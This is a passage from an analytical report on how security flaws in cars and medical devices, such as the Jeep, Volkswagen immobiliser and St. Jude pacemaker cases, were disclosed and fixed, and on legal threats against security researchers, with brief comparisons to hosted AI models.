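Critics call such demonstrations stunt hacking, meaning that researchers design them more for drama than for information. In the Jeep case the critics had good points. Greenberg was on a public highway, among drivers who had not agreed to take part. The story could also lead readers to exaggerate the danger, because the researchers could control the steering and brakes only at low speed, according to their own paper. Fiat Chrysler knew of no attack on its vehicles outside research. Its senior vice president Gualberto Ranieri pointed out, in a statement quoted by Design News, that two experts had needed months to hack the Jeep.

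Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, urged readers not to let "stunt storytelling" overshadow the message. He wrote a day after the story, when there was still no recall. Miller argued in his defence that carmakers had dismissed tamer demonstrations, and the record mostly supports him. But the university teams had already proved in 2011 that a remote attack was possible, so technical novelty cannot explain the Jeep demonstration's effect. Unlike the university papers, the Jeep demonstration named a product that people could buy.

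That weakens the case for demonstrating the hack on a highway. A film made on a closed test track would have shown just as clearly that the Jeep was the car affected, without putting anyone else at risk. It would probably have attracted fewer readers, and nobody knows whether NHTSA would then have asked for a recall.

Some of the apparent effects of the article had begun before it. Two US senators introduced a car-security bill on the day the article appeared, according to Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015), but they must have drafted it beforehand, and Congress never passed it. About a week later, another researcher publicised a flaw in GM's OnStar phone app. Korosec's *White hat hacker* (2015) described the flaw as still open on 31 July. The big security conferences are held in August, so the two stories would probably have come out close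 together anyway.

### The paper that Volkswagen stopped

The Volkswagen case was about theft. Police had told researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands that cars were disappearing and nobody could explain how. This prompted a study of immobilisers, which keep a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key gives the right coded reply. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) examined a chip used in cars of 26 makes, including Audi, Honda and Volvo. They found several weaknesses and started cars without the original key.

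In November 2012 the researchers informed the chip's Swiss manufacturer, EM Microelectronic. They planned to publish in August 2013, which gave EM nine months' notice instead of the six customary for hardware, according to Communications of the ACM. But EM sold the chips to Delphi, which built them into immobilisers that it sold to carmakers, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

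Volkswagen wanted the researchers to remove the secret algorithm from the paper, and they refused. Volkswagen told the High Court that publication would be "highly damaging" and would help thieves, IOL reported. On 25 June the judge granted a temporary injunction. He recognised the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Verdult still gave a talk at the conference but left out the technical core. A Dutch court had ruled the other way in a similar case in 2008, when the chipmaker NXP tried to stop a Radboud paper on public transport smart cards. That judge put freedom of expression first and found that the researchers had handled the disclosure carefully.

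Volkswagen's argument was stronger than its critics tended to admit. A carmaker cannot repair an immobiliser chip with a download. It would have to replace or re-engineer both the keys and the equipment in the cars. Industry experts quoted in The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal* thought this could cost manufacturers millions. Under the economic model, the repair was so expensive that a deadline might have added exposure without speeding up the repair.

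On the other side, the researchers had extracted the algorithm from software that was on sale, and the police suspected that thieves were already using electronic devices to get round immobilisers. Secrecy therefore protected owners only from criminals without such tools, and it did nothing for future buyers. Verdult and colleagues estimated that a better chip would add at most a dollar to the cost of a car. Some of the weaknesses came from careless configuration, which manufacturers could correct at the factory, and the researchers understood that they had made some of these corrections.

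The full paper appeared in August 2015, after more than a year of negotiation, with one sentence removed. There was still no recall at the end of that month, according to The Next Web (2015). Suppressing the paper had delayed it by two years, and publishing it did not quickly fix existing cars either. The lawsuit had already made the flaw's existence public, so Volkswagen suffered some of the embarrassment of a public demonstration even while the details stayed secret.

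Nobody has shown how many thefts the injunction prevented, or how many the delay allowed. Reports in 2015, including *Volkswagen spent years hiding this huge security flaw* (Matthews, 2015), mentioned that "keyless" theft accounted for 42% of stolen vehicles in London, but that figure covers electronic theft in general. The police singled out BMWs and Range Rovers, and neither is on the researchers' list of cars with the chip.

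Attention seems to have been badly distributed between the Jeep and the immobiliser. The Jeep attack had no known victims and led to a recall within three days. The immobiliser flaw concerned a crime that was already common, and owners were still waiting after almost three years. Drama explains only part of the difference, because US recall law deals mainly with safety defects rather than theft, and software on a USB stick costs far less than new keys and locks. But a company or regulator that set its priorities by the headlines would have put the Jeep first, even if car theft was doing more harm.

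### Tesla, and what made repairs fast

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, told Tesla that it could operate a Model S remotely, including its brakes. Tesla sent out a fix over the air within ten days. Keen Lab then released its film of the hack, and Tesla thanked the team and promised a reward. Tesla also played the flaw down, saying that an attack required a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot nearby and that the risk to customers was very low. By then most of the repair work was done, which had not been true for Fiat Chrysler in July 2015.

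| Case | Who knew, and when | When the public learned the maker's name | Repair | Maker's legal reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | GM and NHTSA, 2010 | 2015 | Late 2014 to early 2015, over the air | None known |
| Jeep | Fiat Chrysler, January 2014 | July 2015 | July 2015, by USB stick, dealer and network block | Called unauthorised manipulation a crime; no lawsuit |
| Immobiliser | Chip maker, November 2012; Volkswagen, May 2013 | 2013, through the lawsuit | Partial changes; no recall by the end of August 2015 | Injunction |
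| Tesla | Tesla, September 2016 | September 2016, after the repair | About ten days, over the air | None; promised a reward |

The speed of a repair is more closely linked to how it can be delivered than to publicity. Tesla could update its cars remotely and needed ten days. GM finished its repair only when it could also update cars remotely, and the immobiliser, which needed new hardware, had no general remedy. Tesla's case may make private reporting look more effective than it is, though, because both sides had reason to publicise a quick success, while slow repairs that both sides keep quiet go unrecorded.

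Publicity seems to have had more effect on the regulator than on the engineers. When researchers told NHTSA about the Impala in 2010, it had the power to seek a recall but did not. In 2015 it asked for one on the day the *Wired* story appeared. NHTSA's power to seek recalls did not help drivers much until something prompted it to act. The two decisions are not a clean comparison, though, because political concern about connected cars had grown in between.

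Tesla can deliver fixes quickly, as developers of hosted AI models can, but that did not make its repair last. After the 2016 attack, Tesla began to require a cryptographic signature on the software inside its cars, a broader defence than patching the reported bugs. Keen Lab got past it the following year, and Tesla had to issue another repair.

### Reporting programmes and regulation

Carmakers began inviting vulnerability reports around this time. Tesla opened a bug bounty in June 2015, a month before the Jeep story, so the story cannot have prompted it. GM followed with a vulnerability disclosure policy in January 2016, and Fiat Chrysler with a bounty of up to $1,500 in July 2016. The timing suggests that the Jeep affair helped prompt these later programs, especially Fiat Chrysler's. Inviting reports was also a change of attitude, since carmakers had spent part of 2015 opposing a US copyright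 exemption for this kind of research.

GM promised not to sue researchers who followed its rules, but at first it offered no money. The rules allowed them to publish only after GM confirmed it had finished the repair, and not at all if there was no completion date. Koscher's team had in effect followed such terms voluntarily, and waited about five years. A programme like this reduces the fear of a lawsuit but also removes the deadline that may have hurried Fiat Chrysler.

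Regulators have since put pressure on carmakers that does not depend on publicity. UN Regulation 155, which UN member countries adopted in 2020, requires a carmaker to have a system for finding and managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must watch for attacks and newly discovered flaws, respond within a reasonable time and report to the authority that approves its cars. The European Union has applied the rule to all new cars since July 2024, and Porsche stopped selling its petrol Macan there rather than redesign an old model to comply. The regulation does not regulate when researchers may publish, and it does not apply in the United States.

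More recent cases involve the websites behind the cars. In June 2024 Sam Curry and three other researchers told Kia that they could unlock and start millions of its cars using little more than a licence plate number. Kia had fixed the flaw by mid-August, and the researchers published their findings in September. In November 2024 Curry and Shubham Shah reported a comparable flaw in a Subaru staff portal. Subaru fixed it within a day, and the two researchers published in January 2025. Neither company took the researchers to court, and both fixed the flaws before the publicity, although Curry was well known for publishing his findings.

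The companies fixed these flaws quickly because they controlled the servers, but the same kind of mistake kept recurring. In January 2023, Curry had already listed Kia among many carmakers with similar flaws. At Subaru, the researchers could also see a year of a car's location history. The patch blocked outsiders from that history, but Subaru employees could still see it because the company had designed the portal that way.

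## Medical device hacking: regulators, short sellers and slow fixes

A pacemaker is much harder to fix than Subaru's staff portal. The manufacturer has to change a computer inside a patient's chest, and in the United States may first need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2008, researchers have disclosed flaws in medical devices through academic papers, conference talks, private reports and, in one case, a deal with an investor betting against the manufacturer.

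### Two early demonstrations

In 2008, a team of computer scientists and a cardiologist published an attack on a Medtronic implantable defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. The team included Tadayoshi Kohno, who later worked on the Chevrolet Impala study. With radio equipment a few centimetres from the device, the researchers could read a patient's data, change the settings and trigger a shock. They left out the details an attacker would need and said their findings should not put patients off having an implant. Medtronic said the risk was very low, and no recall followed.

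Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, attacked his own insulin pump and described the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2011. He withheld the manufacturer's name for three weeks, then identified it as Medtronic and complained that the company was ignoring the problem. Medtronic again called the risk very low.

The talk had more effect in Washington. Two members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate. In August 2012 the office recommended that the FDA pay more attention to deliberate attacks when it reviews devices. Medtronic had no way of updating its older insulin pumps and did not recall them until June 2019.

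### Hospira's drug pumps

In May 2014, Billy Rios privately told the US Department of Homeland Security about flaws in Hospira's LifeCare PCA3, a hospital pump that delivers medicine into a vein. The department's ICS-CERT team, which handles flaws in industrial and medical equipment, raised them with Hospira. Rios also urged the company to check its other pumps. Five months later, according to Threatpost's *Many Drug Pumps Open to Variety of Security Flaws*, he heard that Hospira was "not interested in verifying that other pumps are vulnerable".

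In April 2015 another researcher, Jeremy Richards, published the same flaws. ICS-CERT issued a public advisory on 5 May, and the FDA warned hospitals about two LifeCare models on 13 May (Campus Safety, *FDA Urges Hospitals to Stop Using Pumps Due to Hacking Vulnerabilities*, 2015). Publication led to both public warnings within weeks, after a year of private reporting had produced none.

The private report seems to have produced some engineering work, although Threatpost wrote that nothing ever came of it. ICS-CERT's *Hospira LifeCare PCA Infusion System Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2015) shows that by May 2015 Hospira had developed a new version of the pump to address the flaws. It is unlikely to have done so in the few weeks after Richards published. The new version was awaiting FDA clearance, so the agency was warning hospitals about a pump while still reviewing its replacement.

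In the meantime, exploits for some of the flaws were public, and most of the flaws took little skill to use. Hospitals could disconnect the pumps from their networks, but staff then had to update each pump's library of drug settings by hand, which ICS-CERT warned was laborious and prone to entry errors. Such an error could harm a patient, which no hacker was known to have done.

Rios then bought other Hospira pumps and found identical software in several, including the Symbiq. The FDA asked him to withhold this finding, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. He refused, arguing that hospitals deserved to know immediately.

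The Symbiq also had a flaw that could let an intruder on the hospital network change a patient's dose. On 31 July 2015, the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015) urged hospitals to stop using the pump. Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for unrelated reasons, and had announced its retirement in 2013, according to ICS-CERT's *Hospira Symbiq Infusion System Vulnerability* (2015). The warning therefore sped up a withdrawal that was already under way and probably cost the company little, which makes it less of a success for public disclosure than it appears.

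### Betting against St. Jude

In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. It took them to Muddy Waters, a short seller, instead of to the manufacturer. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. Muddy Waters agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, The Fiscal Times reported. The two companies published their claims on 25 August 2016, and St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). By comparison, the average share-price loss in Telang and Wattal's study of software flaws was about 0.6%.

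MedSec's Justine Bone defended the decision by citing a long history of lax security at St. Jude. She said in an interview summarised by Threatpost that researchers had approached the company with a batch of flaws in about 2013. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode gave Pierson, Ablan and colleagues (2016) a more commercial explanation, which was that researchers earn nothing for their work when they give a flaw to a company for free.

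The FDA later found evidence that supported Bone. Its warning letter, *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), describes a security assessment dated 2 April 2014 that St. Jude had commissioned. The assessors had identified a universal unlock code in the defibrillators as a hazard, but St. Jude regarded the code as a safety feature for emergencies and did not count it as a hazard. St. Jude also left the assessors' findings out of its risk ratings, which made several poorly controlled risks look acceptable. The company had had a private warning for more than two years.

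St. Jude called the Muddy Waters report "false and misleading". On 6 September it sued, accusing the defendants of spreading false information to push down the share price, according to Bloomberg Law's *St. Jude Sues Muddy Waters Over Heart Device Allegations* (2016).

Some of the criticism was fair. Muddy Waters had presented error messages as proof that an attack could crash a defibrillator, but researchers at the University of Michigan got the same messages from a healthy device because its wires were not connected to a heart. Kevin Fu, a leader of that team who had also worked on the 2008 attack, described the report as inconclusive rather than false in the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016).

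The defendants answered in court with the *Preliminary Expert Report of Carl D. Livitt* (2016), in which Livitt found their claims "by and large, accurate". St. Jude had told the court that its bedside monitors, which collect data from implants, could not change a patient's treatment. Livitt's team used one to switch off a defibrillator's therapy and to trigger a shock.

The defendants had hired Livitt's company, MedSec supplied the devices, and the team followed MedSec's instructions instead of looking for flaws of its own. Even so, the tests directly contradict St. Jude's statement about the monitors. They are compatible with the Michigan findings, because Fu's team had questioned the evidence for one attack and Livitt's summary rests mainly on others. By May 2017 the FDA had confirmed that a hacker could drain an implant's battery or cause inappropriate shocks, according to Star Tribune's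 *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017), though nobody had documented such an attack on a patient.

On 9 January 2017, St. Jude fully released a fix for the bedside monitors, 137 days after Muddy Waters published its report. St. Jude had responded far less to the 2014 assessment, so the publicity probably sped up the fix. But an FDA investigation and a pending $25 billion takeover by Abbott Laboratories also gave the company reasons to act.

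The company also approved its formal request for corrective action only on 7 February, about a month after the full release and on the day FDA inspectors arrived. In its April letter, the FDA complained that the company had not confirmed that the cause had been fully investigated or that testing of the fix was complete.

The same letter describes a deadlier problem. Batteries in some St. Jude defibrillators could short-circuit and run down early. The company had evidence of this from its supplier, yet it repeatedly recorded the cause as undetermined and did not tell its medical advisers about a death linked to the fault. It recalled the devices in October 2016, but doctors implanted seven more of them that month. St. Jude had mishandled the battery problem for years before Muddy Waters became involved, so the hacking dispute cannot have caused the mishandling. But as with the Jeep and the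 immobiliser, the hacking flaw got more publicity than the fault that had killed someone, despite having no known victims.

Abbott inherited the lawsuit when it completed the takeover in January 2017. In May, Muddy Waters posted a clause from Abbott's proposed settlement on Twitter. The clause would have barred Muddy Waters from telling the FDA or Homeland Security about security flaws in Abbott's devices unless it was subpoenaed, and even then it would have had to give Abbott 14 days' notice. Abbott confirmed the wording but said the next sentence disclaimed any wish to interfere with government inquiries. Neither side released the full proposal. As Muddy Waters read it, Abbott was trying to buy silence towards the regulator as well as the public, which could have been worth much more to the company than public silence alone.

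### The risk of repairing an implant

The FDA approved a repair for the pacemakers on 23 August 2017, almost a year after the Muddy Waters report, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* (2017). The recall covered 465,000 devices in the United States. Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) that it was the first of its kind to affect implanted devices. Patients did not need surgery. The American Hospital Association (2017) told its members that a clinic could install the new software in about three minutes.

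However, ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) warned that a failed update could make the pacemaker lose its settings or, at worst, stop working altogether. It advised doctors to consider updating the pacemakers of patients who depended on them only where staff could pace the heart temporarily or replace the device.

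The FDA estimated from the maker's experience with earlier updates that the update had a 0.003% chance of making a pacemaker fail completely. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if all 465,000 patients had accepted it. That is a real harm when there have been no known attacks, although an attack might become more likely over an implant's remaining years. The FDA therefore told doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit and decide case by case. It later reported that about 0.62% of the updates had left a pacemaker in backup mode until technicians intervened, with no deaths or serious injuries.

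A patient who declined the update could thus have had good medical reasons. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a paid member of Livitt's team, did not know how many patients had received the update when he wrote *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*. Green explained that manufacturers can't simply add stronger access controls because doctors in an unfamiliar emergency room may need to access an implant immediately, and a forgotten password could be deadly. He described the lawsuit as ongoing, even though the recall had already begun.

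Defibrillator patients waited until April 2018 for an update, about 600 days after the Muddy Waters report. Two older models could not accept it. Doctors could permanently switch off the radios in those models, but NCCIC's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* (2018), from the federal centre that housed ICS-CERT, advised against this for most patients. Without the radio, they would have lost home monitoring, which improves survival.

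### Coordination, and a standoff with Medtronic

Radcliffe had a better experience with his second insulin pump. In April 2016, while working for the security company Rapid7, he reported flaws in the OneTouch Ping, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Animas. Rapid7 and Johnson & Johnson coordinated their announcements in October, and Johnson & Johnson wrote to about 114,000 patients. It had no patch, but patients could switch off the pump's remote control or limit the size of a dose. Those who switched off the remote lost a convenience that many had probably bought the pump for.

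The contrast with 2011 does not show that Radcliffe's new approach made the difference, because the two cases involved different companies, Medtronic and then Johnson & Johnson. In January 2016, the FDA had also published draft advice on handling such reports. The uproar over St. Jude may have encouraged Johnson & Johnson to be open by October, but the company had been working with Radcliffe for months before the uproar began.

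Rios had less success with Medtronic. In January 2017 he and Jonathan Butts reported flaws in the system that delivered software to Medtronic's programmers, the machines doctors use to adjust implants. The company maintained that the risk was acceptable. In August 2018 the two researchers demonstrated their attack at Black Hat. That October, after a review by the FDA, Medtronic disconnected about 34,000 programmers from its online update system, and its staff began installing updates in person.

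The fix came about 21 months after the report and two months after the demonstration. It required no surgery or new hardware, so technical difficulty does not explain the delay. This case is some of the better evidence that a public demonstration can end a dispute, although the FDA's review could have produced the same result without the demonstration.

Rios and Butts also worked on older Medtronic insulin pumps, the family Radcliffe had attacked in 2011. In June 2019 they gave FDA officials a private demonstration of a phone app that could control the pumps. Medtronic announced a recall later that month and offered replacements. Some patients did not want a replacement because they had used the insecure radio link to build their own automatic insulin systems, which newer pumps did not allow.

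| Device | How the finder disclosed the flaw | Time to a remedy | Cost of the remedy to patients or hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic defibrillator, 2008 | Academic paper without the full method | No recall | None |
| Medtronic insulin pump, 2011 | Conference talk, maker named later | Almost 8 years | Replacement pump; loss of home-built systems |
| Hospira LifeCare pump, 2014 | Private report; another researcher published in 2015 | Over 12 months | Manual updates if disconnected |
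| St. Jude implants, 2016 | Short seller's report | 137 days for monitors, about a year for pacemakers, 600 days for defibrillators | Clinic visit and a small risk of failure |
| Animas insulin pump, 2016 | Coordinated disclosure | About 6 months, without a patch | Loss of the remote control, or dose limits |
| Medtronic programmers, 2017 | Private report, then a stage demonstration | About 21 months | Updates in person |

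### How the FDA changed the incentives

In December 2016 the FDA published its final guidance on security flaws in devices already on the market. It asked manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure policies and offered them an incentive to act quickly. A company ordinarily has to report to the FDA when it corrects a device to reduce a health risk. The FDA said it would not enforce this requirement for a serious security flaw if nobody had died or suffered serious harm and the company warned its customers within 30 days, distributed a fix within 60 and belonged to a group that shared information about threats.

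The 60-day limit gives manufacturers a reason to hurry even if nobody publicises the flaw, because it runs from when the company learns of the flaw, including through a private report. St. Jude would have missed the limit by a wide margin, even counting only from the Muddy Waters report. The guidance also made clear that most routine security patches do not need prior FDA review, which removed one common reason for delay. But the guidance was not binding, and a company that missed the limit lost only the exemption.

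Congress made some of these expectations compulsory in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the law on medical devices. Since March 2023, companies applying to sell a new device that runs software and can connect to the internet have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure. They must also be able to supply patches and must list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that does not meet these requirements.

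In its 2017 letter to Abbott, the FDA had already threatened to withhold approval of related high-risk devices until the company corrected its violations. Section 524B puts comparable pressure on every applicant before a researcher has found a flaw. It generally does not cover older devices unless the manufacturer seeks approval for a change to them. It requires repairs within a "reasonable" time without specifying how long that is, and it does not protect researchers from lawsuits.

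Some evidence suggests that manufacturers became more open. The security company MedCrypt reported in 2018 that disclosures of medical device flaws had risen by about 400% per quarter since the 2016 guidance. But the increase began a few months after the St. Jude affair, which may have encouraged both researchers and manufacturers to come forward. The figure also doesn't measure repairs, since a company can disclose a flaw long before fixing it.

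### Cars, devices and hosted AI

Publicity rarely produced a repair by itself in either industry. The demonstrations of 2008 and 2011 attracted much attention, but regulators took no action against Medtronic at the time, and it kept its products on the market. Regulators acted within weeks of the Jeep and Hospira disclosures. They had gained experience and stronger rules by then, so the cases are not a controlled comparison, but they fit the view that publicity works mostly by prompting someone who can make the company act.

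Publicity is not always needed to get a flaw addressed. The 2019 insulin pump recall followed a private demonstration to officials. Companies also sometimes act before they are ordered to, as St. Jude did when it released its monitor fix before the FDA sent its warning letter. Pressure from investors may have mattered as much in that case as pressure from the FDA, but no public record separates the two.

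The industries differ more in how risky a repair is for the user. Jeep owners had little reason to refuse a free software update, and the recall eventually reached nearly all the cars. A pacemaker patient might reasonably refuse an update that could stop their heart, so a regulator that demanded nearly every device be updated could do harm. Hosted AI models don't exactly match either case, because a new safety classifier doesn't carry that risk but users can't decline it.

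The FDA approves pacemakers before they are sold, but no US agency approves an AI model's safeguards before release, so none can withhold approval from a developer that has no disclosure plan. The directive that suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 was closer to a recall, since it came after the product was in use.

Outsiders also have more freedom to test a device they own than a hosted AI model. When Hospira declined to check its other pumps, Rios bought some and checked them himself. Fu's team tested a St. Jude defibrillator without the company's help and showed that part of the Muddy Waters evidence was weak. A researcher who doubts an AI developer's account of a jailbreak cannot buy a copy of the hosted model, and the model may have changed since the demonstration.

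## Legal threats and their effect on researchers

Companies were sending lawyers' letters to people who found flaws in their products long before AI developers could close a researcher's account. Volunteers have collected many of these episodes in *Research Threats*, a public list kept by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The list contains more than 60 confirmed cases between 2000 and April 2023, including the Volkswagen injunction. Many of the cases, including two of the best known, concern conference talks.

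### Two talks and two lawsuits

In July 2005 Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), was due to speak at the Black Hat conference about Cisco's routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers thought an attacker could crash these routers but not take control of them. Lynn had found a way to run his own code on one. Cisco already knew about the flaw he used and had fixed it in new versions of its software that April, without telling customers how serious it was.

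ISS first backed Lynn's talk and then agreed with Cisco to cancel it. Workers tore his slides out of the printed conference books. On 27 July Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The two companies went to court, and he quickly settled, accepting an injunction against further disclosure.

Lynn had already given his talk by the time the lawsuit silenced him. Copies of his slides spread online despite letters from ISS's lawyers, and newspapers that would probably have ignored a technical talk about routers reported on the torn-out pages. The attention may have persuaded some customers to install the update, but there are no figures on whether it did.

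In the Boston case, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, planned to speak at the Defcon hacker conference on 10 August 2008 about weaknesses in the city's subway fare cards. They advertised the talk with the prospect of free subway rides for life. In the days before the talk, they met transit police and the FBI and wrote a confidential report for the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority. The authority sued them on 8 August, and a judge forbade the talk the next day.

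By then the organisers had handed out the slides on a CD. The authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its court papers, which made public some details the students had meant to leave out of the talk. On 19 August a second judge refused to extend the order because he doubted that the federal computer misuse law covered speaking to an audience. According to *Research Threats*, the authority later took the students on as consultants.

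In terms of Arora, Telang and Xu's economic model, both organisations spent resources trying to secure silence and got very little of it. Other companies have had more success. After the card maker HID Global made a legal threat in 2007, Chris Paget's talk on its access cards did not go ahead and the research stayed unpublished. In 2021 a conference cancelled Raphaël Rigo's talk on Xerox printers an hour before it was due to start, citing "pending legal action", and he gave it seven weeks later. Publicity sometimes leads a company to back down. In 2011 the phone software company Carrier IQ withdrew its demands against the researcher Trevor Eckhart soon after they attracted bad press.

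### Police in Malta and Germany

Some of the harshest recent cases are European. In October 2022, four computer science students in Malta told the company FreeHour about flaws in its timetable app for students. They gave the company 90 days to fix the flaws and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. Police strip-searched three of the students, searched their homes and took their equipment. Prosecutors later charged the three and a university lecturer, and in 2025 the government moved to have them pardoned.

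FreeHour said it went to the authorities on legal advice, because the email mentioned payment and set an ultimatum, and because of changes to the front end of its app. The students had offered the software industry's customary 90 days. But a deadline and a question about money looked like extortion to a small company with little experience of security reports.

In 2021, a freelance programmer in Germany found that a password in software from the company Modern Solution opened a database with details of about 700,000 online shoppers. The company went to the police. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined the programmer €3,000 for using the password, even though the company had left it in readable form in a program it gave to customers. An appeal court upheld the fine later that year. Also in 2021, Lilith Wittmann exposed flaws in an election campaign app. The Christian Democratic party (CDU)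 pressed charges against her but withdrew them after a public outcry and apologised.

Researchers' legal protection in the European Union depends heavily on where they live. Rampášek and colleagues compared the rules in ten member states and described the protection as fragmented and insufficient.

### What a list of cases leaves out

A list like this cannot show how common threats are. It omits the cases where researchers disclose flaws without trouble, as Project Zero has done with thousands, and it misses most of the threats that companies make in private. In one survey of 110 researchers, 24 had received a legal threat, which is more than a third of the number the list has collected worldwide in over two decades.

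The list probably also exaggerates how often threats backfire, because researchers who defy a threat can talk about it publicly, while those who give in may have signed an agreement not to. It cannot include research that someone decided not to begin.

Deciding what counts as a threat against legitimate research also takes judgement. Indian police arrested Hari Prasad in 2010 after he helped expose flaws in voting machines. The maintainers list him among the confirmed cases, but also in a separate table for people whose conduct crossed the line, because the machine he tested was apparently stolen. They are open about such doubts, but they are also campaigners, and their account of the Maltese case calls the company's staff "imbeciles".

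Threats tend to come when researchers disclose their findings. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, concluded that nearly every documented case of researchers being treated badly involved disclosure. This is partly inevitable, since a company can't threaten researchers over work it doesn't know about. Private reporting can also bring threats. Gianni Gnesa withdrew a 2015 talk on surveillance cameras after a manufacturer he had warned in advance threatened legal action.

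None of the entries concerns a jailbreak of an AI model. That is only weak evidence that AI developers don't threaten people, because the latest entry dates from five months after ChatGPT was released.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

The best attempt to replace anecdotes with data is *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues. Their first experiment tested how companies respond when a researcher asks for permission to examine a product for security flaws. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 makers of consumer technology, from start-ups to some of the largest companies in the United States, asking each about one product.

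Only 15 companies agreed. Five refused and 39 never replied. Ten more began a conversation that reached no decision. The team ended the remaining six exchanges, mostly because the company insisted on a phone call and the experiment allowed only written messages. Some of those six might have agreed on the phone.

Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from only 2 of 20, after the team excluded exchanges it had ended and companies that might never have seen the request. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suggest that companies expect academics to be more cooperative and know that suing a university looks bad. A university may also defend its staff in court, so the researchers with the most legal protection were also the most likely to get permission.

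Most of the companies that gave permission wanted advance warning of any findings. Four wanted editorial control over what the researcher published, and two wanted an NDA. Permission on those terms protects a researcher from a lawsuit but gives the company a veto over disclosure.

The experiment shows that researchers could seldom obtain legal certainty by asking for it, though silence is not a threat and a company may ignore a stranger's email for many reasons. Three other researchers agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retribution from companies, the kind of fear the experiment was meant to study.

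### Fear and abandoned work

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues then surveyed researchers, inviting 1,369 people who had posted to security mailing lists and getting usable answers from 110. To avoid leading respondents, they mixed the question about legal concerns with four about ordinary reasons for not studying a product, such as lack of time or data. Respondents strongly agreed that legal concerns had put them off a product 1.5 times as often as they did, on average, for the other reasons. They also strongly disagreed slightly more often, so legal risk seems to matter a lot to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

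Two other surveys asked similar questions. A working group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations, convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* in 2016. Two journalists who cover security, Whittaker and the pseudonymous Dissent Doe, surveyed researchers and other journalists for *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026).

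| Survey | Respondents | Fear and threats | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | 49% had feared legal action; 22% had received a threat | About 26% had dropped or changed a project out of fear |
| NTIA | 414 researchers | 60% gave legal threats as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw | 4% did not usually report the flaws they found |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | 52% of the researchers had received a legal threat | 63% of those threatened did not retract or change their work |

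In all three surveys, many people were afraid or under threat and carried on anyway. The gap between fear and behaviour is widest in the NTIA survey, which concluded that fear of legal action was not a barrier in itself but might change how people disclosed. Its figure of 4% probably understates the effect of that fear. The survey asked about usual behaviour, so a researcher who reported nine flaws and kept quiet about a tenth would count as someone who reports. It also asked only about flaws that people had already found, so it missed cases where they were too nervous to examine a product at all.

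People's accounts of their own motives are not very reliable either. In the 2017 survey, a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had made them avoid a product. Some may have thought of this as prudence rather than fear, and others may have answered carelessly.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Roughly 29 people in the 2017 survey had dropped or changed a project out of fear, which is 26% of those who answered but only 2% of those invited. The lower figure would be right if everyone who ignored the invitation had nothing to report. That is an extreme assumption, but people with a grievance are more likely to respond, which would make the 26% too high. Doe and Whittaker expected the same bias in their own sample. A survey of active researchers also misses people who have already left the field, which would bias the result in the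 other direction.

Flaws also go unreported for reasons other than legal fear. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 hackers, almost a quarter said they had failed to report a flaw because the company concerned had no channel for reports, according to Carly Page in *25 per cent of hackers dont report bugs* (2018). HackerOne runs bug bounties and sells such channels, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but the lack of a channel can prevent disclosure even without a legal threat.

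An abandoned project may not reduce the total amount of research. Several respondents in 2017 said they avoided companies known for threatening people. If they studied a friendlier company's product instead, the total stayed the same, but the most aggressive companies' products got less outside testing. That is bad for those companies' customers, and a survey that counts only abandoned projects will not show it.

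### What researchers say in interviews

Interviews can show how legal threats deter researchers, but not how often. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents spanning more than 30 years. They also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals who support researchers. Some of the researchers had abandoned projects, withdrawn talks or left whole areas of study.

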